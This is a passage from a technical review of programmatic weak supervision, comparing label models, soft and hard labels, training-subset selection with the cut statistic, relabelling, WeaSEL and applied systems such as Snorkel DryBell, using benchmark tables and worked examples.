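The correlation for each classification dataset is noisy because it is based on only four label models, some of them less than half a point apart. Still, the correlation is higher with hard labels than with soft labels on nine of the 14 datasets and lower on only two. A likely reason is that label scores ignore the probabilities in soft labels.

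SemEval, a task of sorting the relation between two words into nine types, illustrates this well. Four label models have the same label score there:

| Label model | Merged labels | Neural network, hard | Neural network, soft | BERT, hard | BERT, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by class frequency | 71.0 | 72.4 | 83.8 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| Data programming | 71.0 | 72.8 | 79.2 | 71.1 | 83.9 |
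| MeTaL | 71.0 | 73.0 | 74.3 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Dawid and Skene | 71.0 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Majority vote | 77.3 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 83.9 | 85.0 |

The choice among the four tied models changes the classifier's score by at most 1.2 points with hard labels, but by 11 to 13 points with soft labels. Comparing only the merged labels would not have revealed this difference.

### Label scores that include guesses

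The published label scores are also an imperfect measure of training label quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues score each label model on the whole test set, including examples on which no source votes and majority vote guesses at random. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on ChemProt, where the task is to classify how a chemical and a protein interact. Majority vote is right on 55.1% of the examples with at least one vote. Including random guesses for the rest lowers its accuracy to 49.0%, the figure in WRENCH.

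The effect is much larger on Spouse, where the rules vote on only 26% of the training sentences and about 7% of sentences are positive. If the test set is similar, guessing at random on sentences without votes wrongly marks about a third of all sentences as positive, which limits F1 to about 29 however good the rules are. Majority vote's labels score 20.8 and MeTaL's score 46.6, but the neural network scores 22.6 when trained on majority vote's soft labels and 21.2 when trained on MeTaL's. Much of MeTaL's apparent lead may therefore come from sentences that are usually left out when training end models.

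On the chemical–disease task, the rules vote on 91% of examples, so guesses on the rest matter less. MeTaL's labels score 69.6 and majority vote's score 60.3, but the neural networks trained on them score 58.2 and 57.7, respectively. The end model seems to limit performance here, since even when trained on true labels it reaches only 63.0, below the score of MeTaL's labels.

Benchmark scores cannot isolate the effect of a wrong accuracy estimate, because replacing a label model changes other things besides its guesses.

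Small gains in label quality are therefore hard to interpret. *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports merged labels that are, on average over 14 datasets, 1.4 points more accurate than those of the best existing methods. Its label model does not estimate source accuracies for a new dataset. It assumes only that, for each class, most sources are better than random. Many assignments of true labels can fit a given matrix of votes under that assumption, and if all of them are equally plausible, the best estimate is their average.

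There are far too many assignments to list, so Wu and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the average. They generate random vote matrices with random labels, keep the pairs that satisfy the assumption (about one in five), and train the network to predict the labels from the votes. The trained network can label a new dataset in one pass, about six times faster than the alternatives.

The WRENCH results give little reason to expect a 1.4-point gain to carry over to the classifier. In 33 comparisons among the four label models ranked above, one model's labels are better by less than two points. The soft-label neural network trained on the better labels performed better in 19 of them, only slightly more than half.

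### How many clean labels weak supervision replaces

A project that has labelled examples for tuning could train on them instead. Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, argued that on existing benchmarks this often removes the advantage of weak supervision. Zhang, Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with three kinds of classifier. One trains only on clean labels. Another trains on weak labels and uses the clean ones to decide when to stop. The last trains on weak labels and then continues on the clean ones, a step called fine-tuning. Their accuracies with a smaller and a larger clean set were:

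| Dataset | Small set: clean only | Small: weak | Small: weak, then clean | Large set: clean only | Large: weak | Large: weak, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| TREC | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
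| SemEval | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |

Weak labels beat clean labels on all six datasets with the small set, but the reverse is true with the large set. Weak labels followed by fine-tuning still help by 2 to 6 points on IMDb, ChemProt and SemEval, but make almost no difference on the other three.

The sets contain 5 and 50 labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues describe the larger one as "only 50 ground-truth labels", but the count appears to be per class. In their results on ChemProt, which has ten classes, training on clean labels alone gives 68.4% accuracy with 401 labels and 77.3% with 803. An accuracy of 70.7% therefore fits 500 labels, or 50 for each class, much better than 50 in total.

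Zhang, Cai and colleagues attribute weak supervision's poor results to easy datasets with few classes and to badly written sources. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, uses harder text-classification tasks. Banking77 contains bank customers' questions of 77 types and has 209 keyword rules. Amazon31 contains product reviews in 31 categories, and MASSIVE18 contains 18 types of requests to a voice assistant. Claude9 contains sentences from terms of service, and the task is to identify eight kinds of unfair clause. More than 90% of the sentences contain none, and a law student wrote the rules. The benchmark also includes ChemProt with improved rules. BoxWRENCH uses majority vote as its default label model.

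The *crossover point* measures how useful weak labels are. It is the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone performs as well as the better of the two methods that use weak labels. It was below 200 for four of the six older datasets but above 1,000 for Banking77 and Amazon31. On Claude9, training on all 200 clean labels still performed worse than the better method using weak labels.

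A high crossover point does not always mean a large benefit. These are the accuracies with and without weak labels before fine-tuning on the clean ones:

| Task | Clean labels | Weak, then clean | Clean only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | About 60 | 56.5 | 23.6 |
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 86.5 | 84.9 |
| Amazon31 | About 360 | 68.5 | 66.0 |
| Amazon31 | About 1,450 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 79.2 | 79.0 |

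The crossover points for Banking77 and Amazon31 are both above 1,000, but weak labels add 33 points on Banking77 when clean labels are scarce and at most 2.5 points on Amazon31.

The disagreement with Zhu and colleagues is also smaller than the two titles suggest. Fifty labels per class would be 3,850 labels on Banking77, but the benchmark stops at 1,000, or 13 per class. On Amazon31, 50 per class would be 1,550 labels, and weak supervision's advantage is already under one point by about then. Both sets of results are consistent with weak supervision being most useful when each class has only a few clean labels, which can still be a large total when there are many classes.

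Better sources also help. On ChemProt, Zhang, Cai and colleagues removed inaccurate rules, stopped keywords such as "not" from matching inside longer words, and made some rules check how close a word was to the chemical and the protein. The majority label's accuracy on covered examples rose from 55% to 63%, while coverage fell from 86% to 81%. The crossover point, measured by F1, rose from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600.

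Rules can also be reused where hand labels often cannot. For MASSIVE18, the researchers translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English and applied the English rules to them. The resulting weak labels had crossover points above 1,000 in both languages.

### Label models after fine-tuning

Zhang, Cai and colleagues compared four label models on three of their tasks, in each case fine-tuning the classifier on clean labels afterwards. Scores are accuracy, except on Claude9, where they are F1 averaged equally over the classes:

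| Task | Clean labels | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Snorkel | FlyingSquid | Clean labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude9 | 12 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| | 50 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| | 200 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 55.7 | 35.2 | 34.7 |
| ChemProt | 100 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 50.4 |
| | 401 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| | 1,607 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
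| MASSIVE18 | 127 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| | 508 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| | 2,033 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

Majority vote and Dawid and Skene's model do best overall. On ChemProt and MASSIVE18, the choice of label model matters less as the classifier is fine-tuned on more clean labels. The best and worst label models differ by 6.0 points on MASSIVE18 with 127 clean labels but by only 0.6 with 2,033, so enough clean labels can correct errors the classifier learned from a poor label model.

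On Claude9, the gap instead grows to 23 points with 200 clean labels, and FlyingSquid's labels are barely better than no weak labels. The rare classes probably explain this, since 200 sentences contain at most about 20 unfair clauses, spread over eight kinds, and the classifier has to learn about them mostly from the weak labels. Accuracy would hide the difference because almost every sentence belongs to the common class. In a separate set of runs with all 200 clean labels, the classifier was 91.4% accurate with majority vote's labels and 91.3% accurate without weak labels.

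### Sources written by a language model

Most of the sources in both benchmarks are handwritten rules. Zhang, Cai and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write keyword rules from a small set of labelled examples. They compared the coverage and precision of these rules with those of the handwritten ones. Precision here is the share of covered examples that get the right label.

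| Task | Human rules: coverage | Human rules: precision | GPT-4o rules: coverage | GPT-4o rules: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon31 | 63% | 70% | 99% | 26% |
| Banking77 | 58% | 81% | 98% | 62% |
| ChemProt | 82% | 70% | 96% | 56% |
| Claude9 | 100% | 91% | 91% | 15% |

GPT-4o's rules voted on more examples than the human rules in three of the four tasks but were less precise in all of them. The comparison doesn't show which rules would train the better classifier. On Banking77, for example, GPT-4o's rules correctly labeled about 61% of all examples and the human rules about 47%, but GPT-4o's labels contained far more mistakes.

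When GPT-4o classified 250 test examples from each task directly, it did poorly on Claude9 and ChemProt, which need expert knowledge. It did well on Amazon31, perhaps because its training data included the reviews. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these results are not a good guide to how current models would perform as sources or classifiers.

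## Experiments that change how labels are passed to the classifier

A user can train the classifier on the label model's soft labels directly, round them first, discard the uncertain ones or let the classifier revise them during training. Some experiments vary only this step, keeping the votes and the label model fixed. They show how much label error the classifier tolerates on its own and how much a filter can still remove.

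### Soft and hard labels

Soft labels are only as useful as their probabilities are accurate. Take the earlier three sources, each 80% accurate, two of which share errors. When this pair votes + and the third source votes −, the true probability of + is 0.64, but a label model that assumes independence gives 0.96. When the pair splits and the third source votes −, the true probability is 0.20 and the label model gives 0.27. Suppose that a group of examples with identical features contains only these two patterns, and that the features add nothing to the votes. A flexible classifier learns the group's average label:

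| Share of the group where the pair votes + | Correct soft labels | Hard labels | Estimated soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The right prediction is − in both rows. Correct soft labels produce it in both rows, hard labels produce it only in the first, and the overconfident soft labels don't produce it in either.

*Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) analyses a similar arrangement, in which a model with extra information labels examples for a classifier that lacks it. If the first model's probabilities are exactly right, soft labels give a *calibrated* classifier, meaning that 80% of the examples it rates at 0.8 are positive. Hard labels don't give a calibrated classifier, although they can give a more accurate one.

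Real label models are often far from calibrated. Álvarez and colleagues measured calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, on eight datasets. It averaged 0.26 for Snorkel, 0.29 for majority vote and 0.32 for FlyingSquid. On a dataset of animals, majority vote picked the right class 99% of the time but still had a calibration error of 0.26. Its soft labels were heavily underconfident, and rounding them to 0 or 1 would remove nearly all of the error.

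In *End-to-End Weak Supervision*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) compared hard and soft labels fairly directly by training the same classifier on hard majority-vote labels and on soft labels from a vote with nearly equal weights. Hard labels raised F1 by one to two points on three of the five tasks and made almost no difference on a fourth. On the fifth, Spouse, soft labels were better by 5.8 points.

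Soft labels matter more to someone who will use the classifier's probabilities. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a network trained only on zeros and ones tends to become overconfident. In experiments with labels from several human annotators, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that soft labels mainly improved calibration, especially on difficult examples. In some earlier studies, the soft labels also corrected wrong majority labels, which may explain the higher accuracy those studies reported.

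### The cut statistic

Another option is to train on fewer labels. In 2022, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, did this with the *cut statistic*, an older heuristic for finding mislabelled examples. It assumes that similar examples usually belong to the same class, and works as follows:

1. Drop the examples on which no source votes, and convert each of the others into an embedding with a pretrained model such as BERT.
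2. Link two examples if either is among the other's 20 nearest neighbours. Give the link a weight $w_{ij}=1/(1+d_{ij})$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them.
3. For each example, add up the weights of the links to neighbours with a different label. Call this sum $J_i$.
4. Compare $J_i$ with its expected value if labels were random. If a share $P_i$ of all labels are the same as example $i$'s, the score is

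$$Z_i=\frac{J_i-(1-P_i)\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sqrt{P_i(1-P_i)\sum_j w_{ij}^2}}.$$

5. Train the classifier on the fraction $\beta$ of examples with the lowest scores.

If the two labels are equally common and an example has 20 equally distant neighbours, random labels would produce ten disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of 2.24. An example with two disagreements scores −3.6 and one with 14 scores +1.8, so the procedure discards the one with 14 first.

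Lang and colleagues tested all 70 combinations of five label models, seven text datasets from the WRENCH benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, and two end models. They chose $\beta$ on labelled validation data. Selection raised accuracy in 61 of the combinations, and the average gain was 3.65 points. The table gives BERT's accuracy on three of the datasets, with the label model unchanged in each row.

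| Label model | Yelp: all labels | Yelp: selected | SemEval: all labels | SemEval: selected | AGNews: all labels | AGNews: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.9 | 89.5 | 85.2 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 86.3 |
| Data programming | 76.4 | 88.1 | 72.0 | 91.1 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Dawid and Skene | 88.5 | 89.0 | 72.4 | 89.1 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| FlyingSquid | 85.0 | 88.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 86.1 | 85.9 |
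| MeTaL | 83.1 | 88.4 | 58.2 | 65.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 |

Data programming on SemEval gains the most, at 19 points. On Yelp, the filter narrows the gap between the best and worst label models from 12 points to 1.4. Most of the damage from the worse label models on Yelp therefore came from labels that the filter could find without knowing any source's accuracy. FlyingSquid still performs poorly on SemEval with the filter. The classifier trained on its labels gets the same score in every run, so that classifier probably assigns the same class to every example.

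These gains are surprising because BERT supplies both the embeddings and the classifier, so training alone could in principle have made the same corrections. It evidently didn't make all of them.

The gain from selection also depends on the quality of the embeddings. With majority-vote labels on IMDb, selection with ordinary BERT embeddings raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.9%. Embeddings from a BERT model already trained on another, hand-labeled sentiment dataset raised it to 87.2%, so weak supervision alone does not account for the extra gain.

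Selection doesn't need much validation data. The gains for majority vote were broadly similar when Lang and colleagues chose $\beta$ with only 100 labelled examples. When no labelled examples are available, they suggest keeping 60% of the weak labels, which gave a median gain of 1.7 points.

### Precision against coverage

Discarding labels makes the remaining ones more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Lang and colleagues analyse this trade for feature-blind errors. Let $\alpha$ be the share of positive labels that are wrong and $\gamma$ the share of negative labels that are wrong. Their theorem concerns balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the classifier's excess balanced error is at most

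$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{N\pi}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of labelled examples, $\pi$ is the share of them with the less common label, and $V$ measures how flexible the classifier is.

If selection lowers both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ from 20% to 10% without changing the balance of labels, the bound improves as long as more than 56% of the labels remain. If it lowers them from 40% to 30%, keeping just over 25% is enough. The same 10-point reduction therefore justifies discarding more labels when the labels are poor to begin with.

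The theorem doesn't cover most of the experiments, in which Lang and colleagues selected examples with the classifier's own embeddings. It assumes that the sources and the classifier use separate information, such as a radiologist's note and the X-ray itself, and that examples are selected using only the sources' information.

The cut statistic removes isolated mistakes, whose neighbours mostly have the right label, but it can raise the error rate where mistakes are clustered. Suppose a group of similar legitimate comments all contain links, and 70% of them are labelled "spam". A wrongly labelled comment has about six disagreeing neighbours out of 20, and a correctly labelled one has about 14. Selection therefore discards the correct labels first, which raises the group's error rate from 70% towards 100%.

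Selection can also change the class balance, because the score adjusts for how common each label is. If 10% of labels are positive, a positive example scores −6.0 even when half of its 20 neighbours disagree, while a negative example whose neighbours all agree scores −1.5, so selection favours the positive example. This helps keep rare positives but can also keep many false ones. A user who knows the true class frequencies can avoid the imbalance by ranking each class separately.

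### Confidence thresholds

A simpler filter keeps the labels that the label model is most confident about. Lang and colleagues found that on Yelp, the cut statistic selected more accurate labels than this filter for all five label models, especially majority vote.

Majority vote's confidence is the share of votes for the winning class, so a label with a single vote gets 100% and a label with nine votes out of ten gets 90%. A threshold above 90% would keep the first label and discard the second, although the second usually has much better support.

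In *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2023), Li, Zhang and colleagues got better results from confidence thresholds when they used Snorkel's soft labels. With the best choice of other training steps, these thresholds matched the cut statistic to within the error bars on five of six tasks. With majority vote, the cut statistic tended to work better. Calibration therefore matters for choosing examples even when the classifier trains on hard labels.

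A confidence threshold removes labels that rest on weak or conflicting votes, but it keeps the mistakes that dependent sources make together, because their agreement makes the label model confident. In the three-source example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the labels that the model gives a 96% probability of being correct and discards those it gives 73%. The discarded labels are right 80% of the time, compared with 64% for those given 96%.

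### Relabelling and unlabelled examples

One can replace a doubtful label instead of discarding it. Lang and colleagues tried giving each example the most common label among its neighbours, but this largely failed to improve either the labels or the classifier. They argue that discarding is safer because most labels near the boundary between classes may be wrong, and relabelling would spread those mistakes.

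Li and colleagues had more success using the classifier's own predictions as labels. They first train the classifier on the label model's output, then periodically replace the labels with its predictions. A variant adds the classifier as another source and refits the label model.

They also tested *semi-supervised learning*, which uses the examples that have no label because no source voted or a threshold removed the label. One form, self-training, treats the classifier's predictions on these examples as labels. Other forms encourage confident predictions, or predictions that stay the same when an example changes slightly.

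The next table shows what each step contributes when Snorkel provides the labels and RoBERTa is the end model. For each row, Li and colleagues used validation data to choose the best version of each step.

| Steps added to ordinary training | Average accuracy on six tasks | F1 on Spouse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 21.5 |
| Thresholding | 82.6 | 26.3 |
| Relabelling | 82.5 | 33.2 |
| Semi-supervised learning | 82.0 | 34.3 |
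| Thresholding and relabelling | 84.1 | 23.6 |
| Thresholding and semi-supervised learning | 83.4 | 52.9 |
| All three | 84.5 | 53.1 |
| Training on true labels instead | 94.3 | – |

On six of the study's eight tasks (those in the middle column), thresholding and relabelling together recover 90% of the gain from all three steps. Even together, the three steps close less than a third of the gap to training on true labels. With a small neural network as the end model, thresholding and relabelling recover only about two thirds of the gain.

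The rules for Spouse cover a smaller share of examples than those for the other tasks. To test whether low coverage was the reason, Li and colleagues removed sources from some datasets and generated small sets of sources for others. On datasets where more than 65% of examples had no label, semi-supervised learning beat thresholding and relabelling by up to 16 points.

Low coverage alone doesn't make the unlabelled examples useful, though. On IMDb, Yelp and AGNews, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the true labels of only the covered examples. Even when the sources covered 10 to 20% of the data, this classifier scored within two points of one trained on the true labels of all the examples. Semi-supervised learning gave no clear improvement on these datasets.

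On other datasets, including SemEval and a set of online banking queries, the classifier trained on covered examples did much worse. A classifier trained on a random sample of the same size did not, so the main problem was that the sources covered an unrepresentative part of the data. Unfortunately, a practitioner needs true labels to run this test.

Relabelling removes scattered mistakes that the classifier's predictions already contradict, but it can entrench errors that shift the classifier's cut-off. In the earlier set of 1,000 examples, the labels are wrong for 40% of positives and 10% of negatives. A well-trained classifier predicts − for all 200 examples with a true probability of 0.7 of being positive. Relabelling them as − raises the error rate in that group from 31% to 70%. Relabelling also corrects mistakes elsewhere, so the total number of wrong labels rises only from about 180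 to 185, but F1 falls from 0.64 to 0.49.

Adding the classifier as another source carries a further risk because the classifier learned from the other sources and shares some of their errors. A label model that assumes independence will treat the classifier's agreement with those sources as new evidence. Self-training has a related weakness. If no source votes on a certain kind of example, the classifier labels it by its resemblance to other kinds and then learns from its own guess.

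### Training source weights and the classifier together

WeaSEL, the method that Rühling Cachay and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Weak Supervision*, removes the separate label-model step. A neural network called the encoder takes an example's features and votes and produces a positive weight $\theta_i$ for each source. For $m$ sources, the weights always sum to $\sqrt m$. The soft label for class $c$ is

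$$q_c=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad s_c=\sum_{i:\,\lambda_i=c}\theta_i,$$

so it is still a weighted vote, but the weights can differ from one example to the next. If the classifier gives class $c$ the probability $f_c$, the two networks minimise

$$L_{\text{classifier}}=-\sum_c q_c\log f_c,\qquad L_{\text{encoder}}=-\sum_c f_c\log q_c.$$

Both networks update at every step, each using the other's output as a fixed target. The encoder gives more weight to sources whose votes the classifier can predict from the features, and the classifier's predictions move towards the resulting labels.

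Before training, the weights are nearly equal. With nine sources, each is about 1/3, so a single vote gives a soft label of 0.58 and nine agreeing votes give 0.95. The weights still sum to 3 after training, so no soft label can exceed 0.95, which limits how overconfident the labels can become.

The table gives the F1 of the end model on five tasks, with the number of sources in brackets. "Triplet" is FlyingSquid's method, and "triplet mean" averages over many triplets.

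| Training labels | Spouse (9) | Professor or teacher (99) | IMDb (136) | IMDb (12) | Amazon (175) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, hard | 40.7 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 74.1 | 84.2 |
| Snorkel | 48.8 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 80.5 |
| Triplet | 45.9 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Triplet mean | 49.9 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 79.4 |
| WeaSEL | 52.0 | 87.0 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 86.6 |
| True labels | – | 90.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 92.9 |

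WeaSEL scores highest on four tasks. Majority vote beats both triplet methods on every task except Spouse. Rühling Cachay and colleagues point out that earlier papers usually scored majority vote's labels directly instead of training a classifier on them, which made this baseline look weaker than it is. WeaSEL's largest reported lead over the next-best label model is 6.1 points, on Amazon, where it leads majority vote by only 2.4 points. Training directly on the 500 Amazon reviews in the validation set gives 84.2, the same as majority vote and better than Snorkel or either triplet method.

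Every classifier's cut-off was tuned on validation data, so the differences probably reflect how well the classifiers rank examples more than the choice of cut-off.

WeaSEL's advantage largely disappeared when Li and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa. These are averages over the same six tasks as before:

| Training labels | All labels | Selected with the cut statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.6 | 83.1 |
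| Snorkel | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| WeaSEL | 80.6 | – |

The three ways of weighting the sources perform almost equally well, and filtering adds about two points to either of the first two. The results are closer than in the original WeaSEL experiments, perhaps because RoBERTa already corrects many errors that a small network would learn.

Changing the loss can also matter more than changing the weights. On LabelMe, a set of images labeled by 59 crowd workers, Snorkel and WeaSEL both reached about 82.5 to 83% accuracy. Training with a loss based on mutual information raised Snorkel to 85.2% and WeaSEL to 86.4%. On the text tasks, the same loss lowered WeaSEL's F1 by up to 3.4 points. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suggest that the loss relies on assumptions that suit crowd workers better than rules.

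### Duplicated and random sources

Rühling Cachay and colleagues also tested WeaSEL with deliberately bad sources. They took an IMDb rule that votes "positive" when a review contains "excellent", changed it to vote "negative" on all other reviews, and added up to ten copies of the changed rule. The other methods deteriorated quickly, but WeaSEL did not. Positive and negative reviews are equally common, so the new source should be right slightly more than half the time, and "nearly uninformative" describes it better than their term, "adversarial".

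In a harsher test, one source always gave the true label and the others were copies of a single random source. With up to 2,000 copies, WeaSEL matched a classifier trained on the true labels, with an AUC of about 0.97. Snorkel and the triplet methods stayed near 0.5, about the same as guessing, because the copies looked accurate when they agreed with each other.

The result was similar when the random sources were independent of each other. WeaSEL still recovered the true labels with ten random sources, while the other methods failed with three. The agreement rates contain no information about which source is good, even though independence holds, because a random source has an edge of zero. This makes $r_ir_j$ zero for every pair, including pairs with the perfect source. WeaSEL succeeds because it also uses the features, which help predict the true labels but not the random votes.

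However, maximising agreement can give too much weight to a keyword rule, because its votes are easy to predict from the words in a text whether or not they are right. The "excellent" test offers some reassurance, because that source also follows a word. But Rühling Cachay and colleagues found that WeaSEL collapsed to useless solutions when they trained it for too long. They recommend using a small labelled set to decide when to stop training or, without one, forcing the encoder to spread its weight over more sources.

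WeaSEL also depends on the assumption that no source is worse than chance. Allowing negative weights reduced F1 on the two IMDb tasks and Amazon to about 67, the score a classifier would get on balanced data by labelling everything positive.

### Confidence intervals for label probabilities

The intervals that Álvarez and colleagues propose could help a user decide which labels to trust before training. Each interval is the range of average probabilities that a group can have across all assignments of class probabilities $P_i$ to the $n$ examples that satisfy

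$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n P_i(\text{source }j\text{ is wrong})-\hat e_j\right|\le\epsilon_j$$

for every source, where $\hat e_j$ is the estimated error rate of source $j$ and $\epsilon_j$ is the margin around it. The two ends of the interval are solutions to linear programs, which a computer can find quickly.

If the margins contain all the true error rates, the intervals are valid for every group at once. A user can therefore choose which group to look at next based on the first group's interval and still rely on the second interval.

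In their experiments, Álvarez and colleagues estimated the error rates from 100 labelled examples and usually took the standard error as the margin. For an 80% accurate source, that margin is four percentage points. The calculation would give the following ranges for the three sources with shared errors, if the estimates happened to be exactly right:

| Group | Average confidence of the independence model | Labels that are actually right | Range with known error rates | Range with four-point margins |
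|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels with confidence above 0.9 | 98% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 82.5–92.5% |
| Only those where the pair outvotes the third source | 96% | 64% | 55–73% | 36–91% |

From the first row, a user could see that a threshold of 0.9 keeps many more mistakes than the label model estimates. The range in the second row also rules out 96%, but it is too wide to show whether the pair's choice is better than a coin flip. As Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge, the intervals are loose for small groups and when there are few sources.

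The intervals can reveal overconfidence caused by shared errors, because they don't assume independence. They don't show which labels in a group are wrong, and an acceptable average for a large group can hide a smaller group within it that has poor labels. If the 100 labelled examples are unrepresentative, the interval can also miss the true value and make a bad threshold look justified.

Álvarez and colleagues use the same set of possible assignments to produce new soft labels that minimise the worst-case log loss. Across their eight datasets, these labels have an average calibration error of 0.18 and pick the wrong class for an average of 18% of examples, compared with 0.26 and 24.5% for an earlier worst-case method that used the same number of hand labels. They did not train a classifier on either set of labels, so it is unknown how much of this improvement would carry over to a trained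 classifier.

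## Evidence from deployed and applied systems

Most reports on applied weak supervision give only the final classifier's score, which can't show whether an error in the label model mattered. A few also include a score for the merged labels, or results from the same classifier trained on labels merged in a simpler way.

### Snorkel's first applications

Ratner and colleagues (2017) tested Snorkel on six tasks. They worked with the US Food and Drug Administration to extract chemical reactions from research abstracts (Chem), and with the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Stanford's hospital to find mentions in clinicians' notes of how much pain patients felt and where (EHR). The other four tasks were extracting chemical–disease relations, identifying married couples in news articles, detecting abnormal lung X-rays, and classifying the sentiment of tweets about the weather, for which 102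 crowd workers served as the sources.

Each task had two classifiers, one trained on an equally weighted average of the votes and the other on Snorkel's labels. Scores are F1, except for the X-ray task (AUC) and the tweet task (accuracy).

| Task | Label model | Classifier, equal weights | Classifier, estimated weights | Classifier, hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chem | 33.8 | 48.6 | 54.1 | – |
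| EHR | 74.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemical–disease | 38.5 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Spouses | 57.4 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| X-rays | – | 67.0 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Tweets | – | 62.5 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The classifier beats the label model on three of the four tasks where both have a score, mainly by finding more positives. On the chemical–disease task, recall rises from 30.4% to 54.3%, while precision falls from 52.3% to 38.8%. On Spouses, the label model scores higher than the classifier even when the classifier is trained on hand labels, so the classifier limits performance there.

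Estimated weights improve the classifier on all six tasks, by 3.1 points on average. On tasks with a hand-labelled comparison, estimated weights close between half and all of the gap between equal weights and hand labels.

The classifier's gains mostly follow the modelling advantage that Ratner and colleagues measured on the labels. Both are largest for X-rays, followed by chemical–disease, Spouses and EHR. The exception is Chem, where weighting made the hard labels only 0.1 points more accurate but raised the classifier's F1 by 5.5 points, more than on any other task. Only 4% of Chem examples are positive, so overall accuracy can hide large changes in the positive labels. Chem also has only about one vote per example, so there is little conflict to resolve, but the label model can still give a lone vote from a good source more confidence than one from a poor source. Snorkel's rule for skipping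 the label model depends only on hard labels, and it selected majority vote for this task.

F1 can vary much more between sets of sources than it does with weighting. At a workshop, 14 biomedical researchers each had two and a half hours to write sources for Spouses. Their models' F1 ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, whereas weighting added 1.4 points to the version by Ratner and colleagues. The workshop average was 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of hand labels.

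### Classifiers that cannot use the sources' inputs

*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez et al., 2018) adapted Snorkel to train three classifiers at Google. A production classifier has to return a prediction within a fixed time, but many of the sources needed inputs that were too slow, expensive or private to use in production, such as web crawls, monthly statistics and the output of large internal models. Engineers could run these sources offline to label training data, then train a classifier on only the features that were easy to compute in production. The X-ray task has the same structure, since its sources use the radiologist's report and its classifier uses only the image.

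Bach and colleagues scored both the merged labels and the end model for two of the classifiers, one that detects content on a certain topic and one that detects references to certain products. They report F1 as a percentage of the F1 that the same kind of classifier achieved after training on a hand-labelled development set of 11,000 or 14,000 examples.

| | Topic | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Merged labels | 93.9 | 102.7 |
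| Classifier, equal weights | 109.0 | 103.2 |
| Classifier, estimated weights | 117.5 | 105.2 |
| Classifier, only sources that could run in production | 86.1 | 62.5 |

The trained classifier outperforms the merged labels on both tasks, although it doesn't have access to many of the inputs the sources use. By these figures, estimated weights raise its F1 by about 8% on topics and 2% on products. Including the sources that couldn't run in production raises F1 by 36% on topics and 68% on products.

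However, the equal-weight result for topics is doubtful. Bach and colleagues report that this classifier had 54.1% of the baseline's precision and 163.7% of its recall. Their other topic results imply that the baseline's precision was about 1.5 times its recall, which would put the equal-weight classifier's F1 at about 90% of the baseline's, not the reported 109%. If the precision and recall figures are correct, weighting improved F1 by about 30%. Part of this gain could come from a better cut-off, since the equal-weight classifier found more positives but also produced many more false positives.

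The label model that Bach and colleagues describe assumes that the two classes are equally common, although they note that it could estimate the class frequencies. In the topic task, only 0.86% of test examples are positive, so this assumption omits a constant of −4.7 from the weighted sum, which is larger in magnitude than the weight of a 99% accurate source. The labels were still useful despite this error, since the topic classifier matched one trained on about 80,000 hand labels. A better prior might have improved it further.

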